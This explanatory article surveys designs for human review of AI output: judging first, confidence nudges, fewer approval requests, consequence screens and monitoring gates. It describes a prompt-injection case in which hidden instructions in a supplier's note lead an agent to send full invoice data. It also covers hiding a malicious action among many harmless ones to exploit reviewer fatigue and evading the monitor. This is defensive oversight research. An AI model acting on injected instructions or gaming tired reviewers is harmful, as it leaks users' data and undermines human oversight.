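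## Which designs help people who review AI output case by case?

A reviewer can usually spend another minute on a case without endangering anyone, so her interface can do things that a car's can't. It can hide the AI's answer until she has reached her own, flag doubtful answers, send her fewer cases, or give her better evidence about each one.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing designs make people form their own judgement before they rely on the machine. They build on research in medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor about to settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind.

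Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave the idea its best-known early support. They showed 199 people recruited online pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. Some worked alone, and some immediately saw a simulated AI system's suggestion with an explanation. Three other groups used designs meant to make them think:

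- one group answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer;
- one waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear;
- one saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Strictly, only the first of these forces a judgement. The other two give people time to make one.

Together, these three groups relied less on wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion immediately. But they still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction may reject the most effective ones. The designs gave more help to people who enjoy mental effort than to people who don't, though the second group may need it more.

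Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five experiments with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A diagnosis, unlike a route drawn through a maze, usually isn't easy to check.

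### Heart sounds and a failing AI system

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested cognitive forcing with an AI system that got steadily worse. Their 48 participants classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Eighteen participants were final-year medical students, 19 were resident doctors and 11 were more experienced.

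The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. But they had set its recommendations to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half listened and answered first. They then saw the AI's answer and could replay the recording and change their own answer.

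Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there is also the share of AI errors that participants caught. That share was 52% for participants who judged first and 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Over all four blocks, the two groups did about equally well.

The difference in the last block is weak evidence that judging first does harm. The published standard deviations imply a 95% range from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. But a large benefit is unlikely given that range.

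#### Why they gave up correct answers

The judge-first group's initial, unaided answers did not get detectably worse as the AI's performance declined, but from the second block on, participants' final answers were less accurate than those initial answers. Participants who judged first must therefore have replaced some correct answers with the AI's wrong ones.

This was reasonable if they believed the 96% figure. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time on her own, and her errors are independent of the AI's. With only two possible answers, she and the AI will disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

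- the AI is right and she is wrong in 0.96 × 0.25 = 24% of cases;
- she is right and the AI is wrong in 0.04 × 0.75 = 3% of cases.

When the reviewer and the AI disagree, the AI is eight times as likely to be right, so she should switch to the AI's answer. Cognitive forcing makes her form her own answer, but it doesn't show her which answer is better.

She could have noticed the AI's decline from how often she disagreed with it. She should disagree with a 96% accurate AI in about 27% of cases. If the AI is always wrong, she will disagree with it every time she is right, which is 70–80% of cases. Yet only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes in the system. In the judge-first group, participants' confidence in their own first answers dropped sooner than their trust in the AI.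 Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's reported accuracy led participants to question their own judgement instead of the AI's.

If doctors record their judgments before the AI can influence them, a hospital's software could count disagreements with the AI across the whole staff, and do so more reliably than a busy doctor. Those counts might help the hospital detect a failing system even if judging first doesn't improve individual decisions, although the trial did not test this. Assessing each case independently may also preserve doctors' skills, though it takes some time.

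#### Limits of the trial

The blocks always came in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the later results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a visual trace from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong, so they can't separate the effect of this mismatch from the effect of an AI that was always wrong. Real faults may also be subtler or intermittent.

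Participants worked in a quiet room without a patient, a medical history or competing demands. A real clinic would give doctors more information to check the AI against, but less time to do it. Experience made no detectable difference, but the trial had only 11 experienced doctors and could easily have missed an effect.

The first block may be the most relevant to ordinary work, because the AI was still fairly reliable. It was right on 90% of recordings, while participants using it gave the right final answer on 81%.

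### A traffic light for doubtful advice

Another approach is to tell the reviewer which answers to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had trained in using AI. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, as in the team's earlier trial of faulty chatbot advice. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

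One group also received a nudge, a change in presentation that leaves people free to choose. When a doctor opened the recommendation, she first saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests. Below that was a rating of this particular recommendation, with a coloured light. The trial's registry entry, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, explains how the light worked. Three language models each stated how confident they were in the recommendation, and their average set the colour:

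- red if it was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy;
- orange if it was above that but below 100%;
- green if it was 100%.

For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90% and the models gave 95%, 90% and 70%, the average would be 85% and the light would be red.

Doctors who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than doctors who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4–13.9). This is encouraging, but the score combines all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the nudge also made doctors use correct advice less. The same overall gain could come from a 15.2-point rise on the three faulty cases and no change on the three sound ones, or from a 20.2-point rise on the faulty cases and a 5-point drop on the sound ones.

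The difference matters because a hospital would soon stop using a chatbot that was wrong half the time. In the second scenario, the nudge would lower the average score if fewer than about one in five recommendations were wrong (5 ÷ 25.2 ≈ 20%). The researchers planned to compare the nudge's effect across the three colours, which would help settle this.

The trial probably also made the light look more reliable than it would be in use. Language models may easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted into sound advice but miss one that they would have made themselves. One of the three rating models, GPT-5.1, also generated the recommendations.

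The nudge did not require doctors to commit to an answer first, so it is not cognitive forcing. It may have helped because it gave them a reason to doubt one recommendation more than another, which judging first does not.

### Asking less often

Both designs still expect the reviewer to think about every case. Some designers would instead send her fewer cases, so that she has enough attention for the ones that matter. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a coding agent whose risky actions go to a human reviewer while the rest run automatically. In the model, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depends on how many requests she has already handled:

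- r = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C) once n is greater than C, but never less than 0.2.

Here r is her catch rate, n is the number of requests so far and C is her capacity, the number she can review before she tires. If C is 25, she catches everything in the first 25 requests. Her catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays there.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. Software scores each action's risk and sends those above some threshold to the reviewer. The table shows three hypothetical thresholds, with the dangerous actions spread evenly among the requests.

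| Requests sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions not sent | Dangerous actions she approves | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The reviewer's average catch rate is 94% with 40 requests but 56% with 100, so a larger number of dangerous actions run even though she sees all of them.

This result depends both on the reviewer's fatigue and on the software being good at picking out dangerous actions. If the software chose 40 actions at random, only four of the dangerous ones would reach the reviewer on average, and about 6.2 would run. Sending her everything would then be safer.

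#### What the model leaves open

Turan combined this simulated reviewer with real risk scores for 125 hand-labelled actions. The scores came from software, including a language model. The table shows the results for three capacities.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
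| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No human reviewers took part, so these results show the effects of the assumed fatigue rather than how people behave. The 64% figure is also not a sensible target for ordinary use, because two-thirds of the test actions were classed as needing a person to approve or block them. Even that classification is uncertain, since the labels agreed only moderately when Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three kinds of reviewer.

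The model also shows how an attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. If the system sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, 50 of them are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If it sends only 26%, the attack does not begin to work until there are about 100 harmless actions. This result also comes from a simulation, which assumes that the malicious action looks risky enough to reach the reviewer.

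Turan acknowledges that the model optimistically treats a fresh reviewer as perfect. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts. At those rates, 8.6 of the 10 dangerous actions in the example above would run if the reviewer saw 40 requests, and 8.9 if she saw all 100. Asking her less often helps little if she can't recognise a dangerous request even when she is fresh.

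### Showing what an action will lead to

Sometimes an approval request doesn't contain the information needed to judge it. In an example from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a careful reviewer could easily approve the request.

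The researchers designed a screen that shows the user's original restriction, the exact file and recipient, and the combined effect of the steps so far. In this example, it shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. It links this summary to the recorded events behind it, but leaves the reviewer to decide whether the action breaks the rule.

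They tested four screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
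| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Organising the facts this way may therefore have made no difference to safety, although it seemed to save time compared with the log.

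People also rejected more safe requests as the screens became fuller, so greater suspicion may explain part of the improvement, but not all of it. Their sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory), which measures how well they told safe requests from unsafe ones, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the consequence screen.

The consequence screen did not help people catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with the screen and 7 of 30 with the log. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

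Half the requests these volunteers saw were unsafe, so they had good reason to read carefully. A programmer who has approved hundreds of harmless requests might skip the consequence statement too. At 17 extra seconds per request, reading it would also add about 28 minutes to a day with 100 requests. The screen is therefore better suited to a system that asks about a few important actions than to one that asks about everything.

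### Leaving only selected actions to people

The software that supplies the consequence screen can also block actions itself. Hossain and colleagues tested it as an automatic gate on two small language models working as agents. The agents carried out unsafe actions in 110 of the 240 runs that contained an attack when there was no gate, and in 13 when there was one. The gate also reduced legitimate tasks completed from 214 to 206 out of 240.

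The gate's software can return "unknown" when its records are incomplete. The researchers suggest letting the gate decide the clear cases and sending the unknown ones to a person, with a note of what is missing. In a separate test of 120 unsafe and 120 safe actions, the software returned "unknown" eight times, so a person would have decided eight cases instead of 240. Nobody has tested how well people would decide them. The software also wrongly cleared seven unsafe actions, which would have run without human review.

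#### Trusting another machine

A reviewer who relies on the gate or its summary is trusting another machine instead of the agent. Hossain and colleagues agree, and warn that a confidently worded but wrong summary could cause the automation bias it is meant to prevent. A reviewer who reads that a file contains only totals has less reason to open it. The NHS screening experiment with AI prompts found a similar danger. The nudge carries the same risk, since a wrong green light could make a doctor less careful than no light at all.

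Linking each claim to its evidence lets reviewers check it but doesn't ensure that they will. The researchers want a study that shows people deliberately wrong summaries and counts how many they notice. Until someone runs one, the links are a sensible but unproven precaution.

Still, moving trust to a second machine can be worthwhile if it is easier to test than the first. A monitor that only traces where data came from has a much narrower job than an agent that can write and run anything. The monitor's developers can also test it on thousands of unsafe actions overnight, and fatigue won't affect its performance. Hossain and colleagues' monitor relies on recorded events, not the agent's description of its work, and makes no extra calls to a language model during a check, so it is less likely to share the agent's mistakes.

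But testers can include only the attacks they think of. When the researchers used a strategy designed to evade the monitor, the share of multi-step violations it detected fell from 86% to 75%. When some events were missing from its records, the share fell to 64%, and blocking every unknown case then reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77%. An organisation that adopts such a gate has to keep testing it, just as it should test its reviewers.

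### Planted errors, rotation and practice without AI

Employers can also change how they organise the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the attention and skills it requires. They recommend many measures but do not test them, though evidence from other kinds of work supports some.

| Measure | What researchers have tested | What is still only a recommendation |
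|---|---|---|
| Planting known errors | Short bursts of common targets, with feedback, helped people find rare targets in simulated baggage searches | Using missed errors to decide when a reviewer of AI agents needs a break, other work or retraining |
| Breaks | Rest prevented most of the decline in Mackworth's clock test | A break schedule for people who review AI output |
| Rotation between work with and without AI | A spell of manual control improved monitoring in a flight simulator | Regular rotation for programmers or doctors |
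| Reviewing related actions as a batch | No direct test of catch rates | Showing one complete set of changes instead of many separate requests |
| Separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approval | No direct test of catch rates | Giving the review to someone with no stake in the output |

Planted errors are the most useful of these designs because they measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. If a reviewer approves a planted command, the software must cancel it, as Anthropic's did. A hospital could use old cases with known outcomes, since a false finding in a real patient's record might cause harm.

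If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the margin of error on her catch rate is about 20 percentage points either way. If 25 reviewers face 20 planted errors each, the margin for the whole team is about 4 points. Planted errors are therefore more reliable for comparing interfaces or schedules across a team than for deciding which reviewers need retraining.

Pooling the results would also ease a concern that Mitchell and colleagues raise, that an employer could use this monitoring to judge or punish staff. They also warn of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim for it. A reviewer whose pay depended on catching planted errors could catch more by rejecting everything doubtful, so the employer would have to count rejected good outputs too. Review times are even easier to manipulate, because a reviewer can leave a request open without reading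 it.

Practice without AI is meant to preserve the knowledge a reviewer needs to recognise a mistake. There is some evidence that this knowledge fades. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that after Polish doctors began using AI to find growths in the bowel, their colonoscopies without it found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so AI might not have caused the whole decline. But these doctors were still doing many colonoscopies without AI, so occasional unaided work may not be enough to preserve a skill.

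Employers could test most of these recommendations themselves. A company could randomly assign some of its reviewers to a rotation schedule, leave the others on their usual one, and compare how many planted errors and good outputs each group rejected.
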